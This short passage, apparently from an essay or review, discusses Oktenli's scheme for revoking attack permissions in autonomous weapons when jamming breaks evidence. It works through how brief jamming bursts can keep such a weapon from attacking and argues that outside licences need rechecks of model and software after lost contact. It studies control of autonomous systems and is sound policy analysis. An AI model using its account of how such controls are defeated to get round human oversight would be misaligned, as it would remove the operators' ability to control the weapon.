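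One objection is that an enemy could then protect itself from attack by jamming constantly. Oktenli answers that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It might no longer be allowed to attack, but could still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return to base. This keeps the weapon useful but doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an enemy can jam less often if permissions are slow to return. If permission to attack returns only after 30 seconds of clean signal, a one-second burst every 30 seconds keeps the weapon from attacking, with the jammer on for only about 3 per cent of the time.

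Oktenli writes about permissions inside a weapon, but an outside licence needs a similar rule. After a long break in contact, the holder should check which model and software the machine is running before renewing the licence, because the user, or whoever now has the machine, has had time to change them. The holder should also have a deadline for that check. Without one, a lock triggered by a broken cable could stay closed for weeks because nobody had reopened it.
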